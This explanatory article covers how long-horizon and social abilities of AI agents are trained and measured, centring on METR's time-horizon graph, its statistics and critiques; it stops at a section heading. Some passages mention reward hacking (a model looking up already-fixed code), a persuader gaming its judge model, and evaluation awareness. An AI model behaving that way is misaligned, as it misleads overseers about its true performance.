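# Testing long-horizon and social abilities in machine learning systems

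## What long-horizon and social ability mean, and how training produces them

Long-horizon ability is an AI system's ability to finish tasks that need many dependent steps, such as building a piece of software or running a shop for a year. Social ability is the ability to deal with other agents, human or artificial, by working out what they believe, bargaining with them, working alongside them or changing their minds. Most of the systems researchers now test for these abilities are large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers turn such a model into an agent by letting it act, read the result and act again. They test the agent by comparing it with human programmers, putting it in charge of a simulated business, entering it in a board game or having it argue with volunteers.

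### What "long" measures

In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that researchers use one label for separate properties of the task, the model and the whole system. A task's horizon is the number of sequential decisions or actions between the starting state and completion. A model's context length is the number of tokens it can attend to at once. A system's long-term memory keeps information from one step or session available in a later one.

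Task length, context length and long-term memory can vary independently. Software around a model can summarise old steps so that a long task fits in a short context, though the summary may drop a detail that a later step needs. A model with a long context may still keep nothing from one session to the next. An assistant that stores a user's seat preference has long-term memory even if it never performs a long task.

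In a long-horizon task, dependence between the steps matters as much as their number. A thousand separate sums are not a long-horizon task, because a mistake in one doesn't affect the rest. Writing a program in which each function relies on the previous one requires what Chen and colleagues call coherence, meaning that the agent's actions stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan. An agent that loses coherence forgets an earlier decision, drifts from its goal or declares a half-finished job done. Long-term coherence is the same property over a long run of individually simple actions. Researchers also measure a task's length by how long it takes a human to complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which a statistical fit predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

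### Social abilities

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want or know, and to use those inferences to predict what they will do. For example, someone selling a used van with a worn gearbox uses theory of mind when they realise that a buyer who has seen only photographs knows nothing about the gearbox.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework of cognitive abilities, separately defines several things that the buyer and seller of a van might do. Negotiation is working together toward conflicting goals, in this case over the price. Cooperation is working toward a common goal, such as getting the van delivered by Friday. Deception is misleading someone by hiding or disguising intentions or actions, as when the seller warms up the gearbox before the test drive so that it won't grind. Persuasion is influencing attitudes, beliefs or behaviour, including through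 honest argument. The buyer needs to detect deception, and being good at lying doesn't necessarily make someone good at detecting lies.

A score on one of these abilities is weak evidence about the others. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes in its title a case where models show one ability without another. These abilities are also harder to score than programming. When no rule determines who did well, testers often use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output. They may also collect a human baseline, the result of people who attempt the same test under comparable conditions.

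### Four kinds of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer collects a very large body of text and the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that came next more probable. Formally, it lowers the average of −log p(next token). Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of what people wrote, on every subject they wrote about, but does not reward finishing a task. A model may still learn something about bargaining, since a good guess at the next offer in a transcript depends on what each side wants.

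Supervised fine-tuning applies the same calculation to a much smaller set of chosen examples. It rewards the model for matching the examples and gives no credit for improving on them. The examples might be model answers or full records of an agent completing a task. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, note that a single good record is enough to train on. This makes the method practical where good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build.

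In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task using a set of permitted actions. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The environment consists of the permitted actions and the setting that determines their effects, such as a code repository or a clone of a booking website. A verifiable reward is a score computed by an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer with a known one or running a unit test (a short program that checks whether other code works). Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including methods the designers did not intend. Researchers call the use of such methods reward hacking. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described how a model assigned to fix a program could look up later versions of the code, in which a human had already fixed it.

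In self-play, a system's partners or opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself, and training rewards it for doing well with or against them. The opponents improve as the system does, so the tasks get harder without anyone writing new ones. But copies are poor stand-ins for people, who may not share the habits the copies have developed.

### Capability, elicitation and scaffolds

A system's capability is what it can do when researchers set it up and prompt it well, while its tendency is what it usually does. A model that never bluffs in ordinary conversation may bluff skilfully when the rules of a game call for it, so a test of whether it can bluff has to include such a situation. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and budget that testers use to get a system's best performance. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak, so researchers usually learn less from a failure on a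 test than from a success.

Much of the work of elicitation goes into the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Chen and colleagues report a recurring finding that the scaffold often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold. They also list how to divide credit between model and scaffold as one of the field's open measurement problems. A published score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, even when it is reported under the model's name alone.

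Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its designers say it measures, and ecological validity is how well its results carry over to real conditions. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, threatens both because the model may behave differently when nobody is testing it.

### Does the environment decide which abilities appear?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, asked in 2020 how much the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs comparably to humans on a wide range of tasks, depends on the environment in which a system trains. In 2022 he told Daniel Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that long-horizon ability, or acting coherently over long periods, is one way to understand generality. He expected systems that are competent over five minutes or an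 hour to arrive well before systems that can start a company.

Ngo's argument uses a picture common in machine learning, in which every possible setting of a model's weights is a point on a landscape, the point's height is the model's error on the training task, and training moves downhill. Whether training produces general intelligence then depends on how low the generally intelligent settings lie compared with the rest, and whether the local slopes lead to them. On the easy paths hypothesis, there are many environments where general systems far outperform narrow ones and training can reach them. On the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, and most training gets stuck at narrow skill. Rohin Shah, summarising the argument in the Alignment Newsletter, stressed that the hard paths hypothesis can be true even if general intelligence would be the best solution in most environments,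 because training may never find a way down to it.

The main evidence for hard paths was a series of surprises. Researchers had considered chess a hallmark of intelligence, but the machines that mastered chess, then Go, then the video game StarCraft were all specialists. Philosopher Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives the example of a DeepMind agent that was superhuman at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe against a child. When DeepMind trained an agent on one Atari game, this usually made it harder for the agent to learn another.

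Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since nobody designed the ancestral environment to produce general intelligence. Ngo replied with an anthropic argument. Only generally intelligent beings can raise the question, so they will always find that their own environment was sufficient, whether such environments are common or extremely rare. Human evolution therefore shows that general intelligence can arise this way, but it is weak evidence about how many environments would produce it. Ngo also listed features of human history that may have mattered and that designers may struggle to copy. Several are social, such as large groups, coordinated hunting, teaching, and the advantage of noticing when others break a norm. He imagined other species with as many neurons as humans, without the added weight or energy use, and expected that most would still not develop advanced mathematics. He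 admitted that the same selection effect weakens this guess, because species close to humans share much of the history that produced human intelligence.

The writer Gwern Branwen objected that environments were not holding the field back. Nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good simulator. Agents did badly at the Atari games researchers already had, so more Atari games would not have helped, and OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on less than one full pass through the text it already had. Gwern doubted that researchers would ever have so much computing power that finding hard enough tasks became their main problem. Ngo replied that slow progress on existing environments does not show how much faster progress would be on better ones. He said he was thinking of the coming decades and granted that the case for environments being a bottleneck in 2020 was much weaker.

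Gwern's description of 2020 has held up better than the doubt about the future. Barber and Denain now call making tasks and environments a key bottleneck, and they cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Spending on computing power is still far larger. The present shortage is also narrower than the one Ngo had in mind, since developers lack well-made tasks with sound graders, whereas Ngo meant the lack of an environment that pushes a system toward generality.

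GPT-3 was stronger evidence against the hard-paths view. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Ngo agreed that this was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought, and Shah shifted the same way. But GPT-3 wrote fluently while arguably being unable to reason, so Ngo also saw it as a weaker example of what had happened with Go, where success at the training task had also required less than people supposed.

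The later history fits neither hypothesis neatly. Pretraining on text gave models broader abilities than any game had, perhaps because text covers nearly everything. Developers then built environments to train strong reasoning and agentic work, beginning with mathematics and code. Ord hypothesizes that this second stage deepens the skills developers choose to train but carries over much less to others. If that is right, how well a system handles long and social tasks depends a good deal on whether anyone can train it on them.

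### Why long and social tasks are hard to train on

Slow feedback is the first obstacle to training long-horizon ability. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes up the concept of effective horizon length from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. This is how much data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to the model makes it better or worse. Next-token prediction gives feedback at every token, whereas founding a company or running a political campaign takes years to give any, and no data centre can run either a billion times a day.

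Ord gives rough numbers for the difference. In pretraining, a token carries at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model has learned to predict most text well. The result of a pass-or-fail attempt carries at most one bit, however long the attempt runs, and it carries that much only when success and failure are equally likely. At a 2% success rate, it carries about 0.14 bits. For tasks that take people an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens, so reinforcement learning would get roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining per unit of computing. These are upper limits on what a model could learn, as Ord says, and knowing whether an attempt succeeded is more useful than knowing the wording of a hasty internet comment. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to related work by Ord, adds that there is little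 data on how reinforcement learning scales and that its efficiency has probably improved considerably.

Hard tasks can also produce no training signal. A common algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread. If every attempt fails, every score is zero and the group contributes nothing (*Tev*, 2026). A group is useful only if it contains both successes and failures, which has probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ for n attempts with success rate p. For 64 attempts, this is 73% when p is 2%, and 6% when p is 0.1%. The success rate falls quickly as tasks get longer. In a simulated task in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), a single success took more than 12 million samples.

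If training passes the final reward back to every step, it strengthens redundant steps in attempts that happened to succeed and suppresses useful steps in attempts that failed, as *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) explains. One remedy is partial credit. *T1* (2026), an agent that works through a computer's command line, was rewarded for the number of checks each attempt passed, because complete successes were too rare to learn from. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that a reward for the outcome alone can suffice for long interactive tasks, provided that trainers deal with the mechanisms that stall learning. However, the same paper shows that the training signal collapses on tasks that a model almost never solves.

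Partial credit requires checks, which cost money. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of one training task between $200 and $2,000, with rare cases at $20,000, and named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) notes that collecting and validating reference solutions becomes increasingly slow and expensive as tasks get longer. According to *Tev*, long-horizon tasks exist only in small sets that people wrote for evaluation, and there is no training corpus of them.

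Social tasks require a partner and often can't be checked automatically. Human partners are slow and must be paid. Copies of the model are cheap but may not react as people would. A judge model is also cheap, but a system being trained to persuade can raise its score by persuading the judge. Some results are easy to verify, such as the price in a negotiation. But negotiating well also means not leaving the other side feeling cheated and unwilling to deal again, and a trainer would have to wait months to find out whether that had happened.

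## METR's time-horizon measurements

The best-known measurement of long-horizon ability is a graph from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It plots each model's 50% time horizon on software tasks, measured in hours of skilled human work, and these horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost the graph, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That conclusion follows from the graph only if human time is a good measure of how hard a task is for an AI and success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work.

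### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR first assembles a suite of tasks that a program can score. The suite it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks: 66 short software tasks (SWAA), 157 problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (HCAST), and 5 machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench). The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that each task should be a coherent piece of work that is hard to divide among several people.

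METR then finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in the three fields, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. (For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.) Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

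Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold and adjusts the setup using a small development set of tasks. On the main set, the agent makes six independent attempts at each task, within limits on tokens and time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight attempts, so the number has varied. Language models and keyword searches flag attempts that may have passed by reward hacking, and several people review these and correct the scores. METR also checks that the model had enough tokens to finish. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks per model.

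Finally, METR fits a curve for each model. The curve gives the probability that the model completes a task that takes a human t minutes:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since the probability of success is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of human time, going from one hour to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from ten hours to twenty.

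In a 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR explains that it chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to tasks that resemble each other. Each task in a family of n similar tasks has weight 1/√n, so four variants of one puzzle together count twice as much as a single task, instead of four times. To get a confidence interval, METR redraws the task families, tasks and attempts at random many times and fits the curve again each time.

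### A worked example with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) noted that METR's original time horizons for it were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points are enough to recover the whole curve relating task length to success. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 1.39. At 137 minutes the odds are even, so the logarithm is zero. Going from 25 minutes to 137 multiplies the task length by 5.48, or 2.45 doublings. The log-odds therefore fall by 1.39 over 2.45 doublings, so the slope β is about 0.57 per doubling. This is close to the average of roughly 0.6 in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

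An eight-hour task is 480 minutes, or 1.81 doublings beyond GPT-5's horizon. The log-odds of success are −0.57 × 1.81, or about −1.03, which gives a 26% chance of success. On the same curve, GPT-5 completes about 78% of half-hour tasks and 13% of 24-hour tasks. The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a model with a two-hour horizon will fail some ten-minute tasks and complete some that take a person all day.

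These percentages are averages over many tasks. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent given the same two-hour job twice is therefore likely to get the same result both times, and predicting that result requires knowing what kind of job it is.

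### What the number does not mean

The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, using the time people need for the task as the unit. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent can work for two hours. Agents usually take much less time than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day's work in every job. METR's contractors start each task with little or no background, so their times resemble those of a freelancer or a new employee. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster. The tasks also come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

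Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, METR found that performance dropped substantially when it judged an agent's output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most purposes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

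### From minutes to a working week

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks and found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or because agents could easily reward-hack the task. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of these, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

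The same models had different measured horizons on the new suite. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

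Older models had shorter time horizons on the new task suite than on the old one, and recent models had longer ones, which made progress look faster. For the period since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the new suite, against 165 on the old one. For the period since 2024, it was 89 days, against 109. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

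The software used to test a model also affected its measured horizon. METR had switched from its own testing system to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute, and compared the two on the original tasks. With the switch, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Most of these differences could have been due to chance, but o3 and the older GPT-4o scored significantly better in METR's own system. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the original paper, reports a horizon of around 110 minutes for o3. A difference of 20 or 30 minutes between two models in this range is therefore little evidence of which is better.

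The leading models could soon solve most of the tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at year's end would be 24 hours, but by early March thought this was much too low. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, according to Cotra's essay.

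In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so there was little evidence of the task length at which a strong model's success rate would drop. In June, METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations, and METR could not put an upper limit on its ability. METR still judged, from limited evidence, that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend.

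METR replaced the overstretched graph in November 2026. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about twice the rate Kwa and colleagues found. A week-long horizon also extends the graph further into the range where few people have done the tasks, because each human attempt requires paying an expert for a week.

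### Tasks that need judgment

Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks from AI research in which success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

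To judge how bad the first result is, we would need to know how many designs by human researchers would have satisfied the same staff. Most ideas for new evaluations are probably not very useful, whoever has them. In a task like the second, people have to set the standard, so a model can lose marks by disagreeing with them for good reasons. But METR had already seen signs of weak judgment in a setting where these doubts apply less directly. When it gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model focused on poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. The model also occasionally misread nuanced instructions in the harder software tasks.

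By September, METR (2026) was using a mixture of tests for Claude Mythos 5.1. In one, Sunlight, an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests conceptual reasoning. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, so the result is a number that a program can check. METR (2026) found that the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, improved substantially over Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of a strong result in the speedrun, but still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

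One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning mostly improves what developers can check automatically, since nobody can quickly verify that a research direction was a good choice. The results don't prove this explanation, because judgment may also be harder to learn for other reasons. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and critic of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

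### How firm the numbers are

Estimates near the top of the suite depend heavily on statistical choices. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Failures on short tasks can raise a model's measured 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so when a model occasionally fails them, the fitted curve becomes shallower and can cross the 50% line at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

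METR also tried curves of other shapes, including one from survival statistics that treats failure at a task like a death. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR tested the curves by repeatedly leaving out one family of tasks and predicting each model's results on it from its results on the other families. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model mostly adds noise.

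The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Some tasks rank among the longest only because their times were overestimated, and these tasks inflate the horizons of the strongest models. METR added simulated noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon should be 25–40% lower, but METR warns against relying on that figure because the added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

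Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at this kind of optimisation problem and that a few tasks can change the result substantially.

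If METR leaves out the public tasks and also corrects for noise, the 12-hour horizon falls to 5 hours 20 minutes. At one doubling every 131 days, that difference amounts to about five months of progress. Errors of this size therefore matter less for forecasting AI progress several years ahead than for claims about what a model can do today.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested METR's underlying assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. The paper analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. It fitted a flexible curve to the relation between human time and difficulty. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30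 minutes, and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Because a 3-minute task and a 30-minute task are about equally hard for an AI, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025. The models between them crossed the flat stretch, so their horizons grew faster than their ability. The flat stretch doesn't explain the later growth, which occurred in a range where human time does track difficulty. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, a year later, the horizon rose from one hour to about twelve, doubling roughly every three and a half months. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, especially as new suites include longer tasks.

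A more basic objection is that the tasks are an arbitrary sample. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results included only six samples between two and four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. HCAST's published descriptions reveal what each task is about, so a developer could lengthen a model's measured horizon by training it on such contests. The model really would be better at cybersecurity contests, but readers of the graph would mistake this for general progress on two-hour tasks. METR has since added tasks.

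Other task sets give very different horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's approach to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and got 14.5 hours for GPT-5 and about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, both at least three times METR's figures. But the doubling time of 4.8 months was close to METR's, and METR's own comparison across domains also found similar exponential trends at different levels. The choice of tasks seems to affect the length of the horizon much more than its rate of growth.

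### Records of real work at OpenAI and Google

The tasks that researchers at AI companies give their own agents offer a check from outside METR's suite. In September 2026, OpenAI published records of such tasks in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need, and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a human four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once to steer the agent.

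OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that agents succeeded at 46% of delegated research tasks that take humans two to four hours. Results differed greatly by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). A leading model succeeds half the time on METR's tasks that take humans about a week, while the tasks at which agents succeed half the time in OpenAI's tests take humans roughly two to four hours.

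The writer Ramez Naam considers this gap decisive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success, using OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own staff, with Google's taken from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the most capable models at the start of September, the benchmark-based horizon is 26.7 hours, while the internal horizons are only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which makes the benchmark figure 133 and 177 times as long. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, so benchmarks favor clear-cut work.

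METR gives nearly the same warning on its results page, so few of its researchers would dispute that explanation. The size of the gap is more doubtful. Naam's benchmark figures come from converting the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, into a METR-style horizon, not from METR's own measurements. METR measured an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6, released in February. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have to double about every six or seven weeks, whereas METR's own trend would put it at around four and a half hours. That is still about 22 times OpenAI's figure, so the conversion accounts for a factor of about six in Naam's 133, and the larger part of the gap remains.

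An 80% horizon is also a harsh measure of performance on real work, because some requests fail whatever the agent's ability. A researcher may ask for something impossible or describe the task badly. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks were hopeless for such reasons. An agent with GPT-5's curve would then need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would fall from 25 minutes to less than 5. Its 50% horizon would fall proportionally less, from 137 minutes to about 88. Naam discusses impossible tasks in an addendum to the essay, but any comparison at 80% depends heavily on how common they are. METR's suite contains few of them, because METR removes or repairs tasks it finds to be faulty.

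The hours may not be comparable either. METR's come from contractors new to the task, while OpenAI's are estimates for work that an employee may know well. If an employee needs one hour where a contractor needs three, the same job is a one-hour task in OpenAI's records and a three-hour task in METR's. This would make horizons based on OpenAI's records look shorter even if the agent did the same work. Human help makes them look longer, since OpenAI counts some tasks as successes even though a researcher intervened, and METR's agents work alone.

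The recorded success rate also depends on which tasks people choose to delegate. Researchers avoid giving an agent work they expect it to fail at, which raises the rate. As agents improve, researchers try them on harder work, which lowers it. OpenAI found in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. A two-hour task delegated in October may therefore be harder for an agent than a two-hour task from March, and the records would then understate how much the agents had improved. To remove this effect, OpenAI would have to give old and new models the same random sample of its researchers' tasks, including those nobody thought of delegating.

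OpenAI's public claims have the same problem as METR's graph. In September the company announced that it had built an automated research intern that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its records for November show that agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Both can be true, because a researcher who specifies a three-day task precisely and corrects the agent along the way has done much of the hard part of the research. Some critics replied to Naam that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, but Anthropic has not published records detailed enough for outsiders to check. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for a November report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but, according to Naam, Anthropic required METR to redact the most compelling evidence.

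## Chains of dependent steps

METR's longer tasks are also harder, so its time horizons can't show how much failure comes from length alone. Other researchers have therefore built tasks in which every step is easy and only the number of steps changes.

The simplest prediction for such a task assumes that each step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that a single mistake ruins the attempt. A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. The length at which the success rate falls to s is

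H = ln s / ln p

With s set to 0.5, a model can manage about 7 steps if it gets 90% of steps right, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lets the model manage a chain ten times as long.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. To raise its 50% length from 64 steps to 128, a model has to improve its per-step accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%. The next doubling requires only 99.7%. Task length can therefore double steadily, as in METR's graph, even as gains in per-step accuracy shrink.

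### Does an agent have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's data, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Ord supposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, so it is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of work, however much it has already completed. Its success rate then declines exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

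The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to go right, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

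The success rate of METR's human testers fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, this should fall to 25% at three hours, 6% at six and 0.4% at twelve, but it was still above 20% at twelve hours. Ord gives the twelve-hour prediction as 6.25%, an arithmetic slip that understates the discrepancy. The slower decline may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes. But the same curve would appear if each person had a constant hazard rate and some were much better than others, because the best would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

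In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last. If h is the 50% horizon, the probability of success on a task of length t becomes

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. On a task eight times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a k of 0.6 succeeds 9% of the time, compared with 0.4% at a constant hazard rate. A person with a k of 0.37 succeeds 22% of the time, in line with METR's human results.

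The Weibull model predicts lower success rates on short tasks. With k at 0.6, its 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of its 50% horizon. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long, so Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

The hazard rate can fall even if agents don't get more reliable as they work, because mixing easy and hard tasks has the same effect as mixing strong and weak people. GPT-5's uneven results on tasks of similar length suggest that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes a model without a chain of subtasks. It treats a task's duration like a chess player's rating, so a long task is like one strong opponent rather than a series of weak ones. This model explains the data about as well as a constant hazard rate does. METR's data can't settle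 which explanation is right, because its long tasks differ from its short ones in much more than the number of steps.

### A running sum

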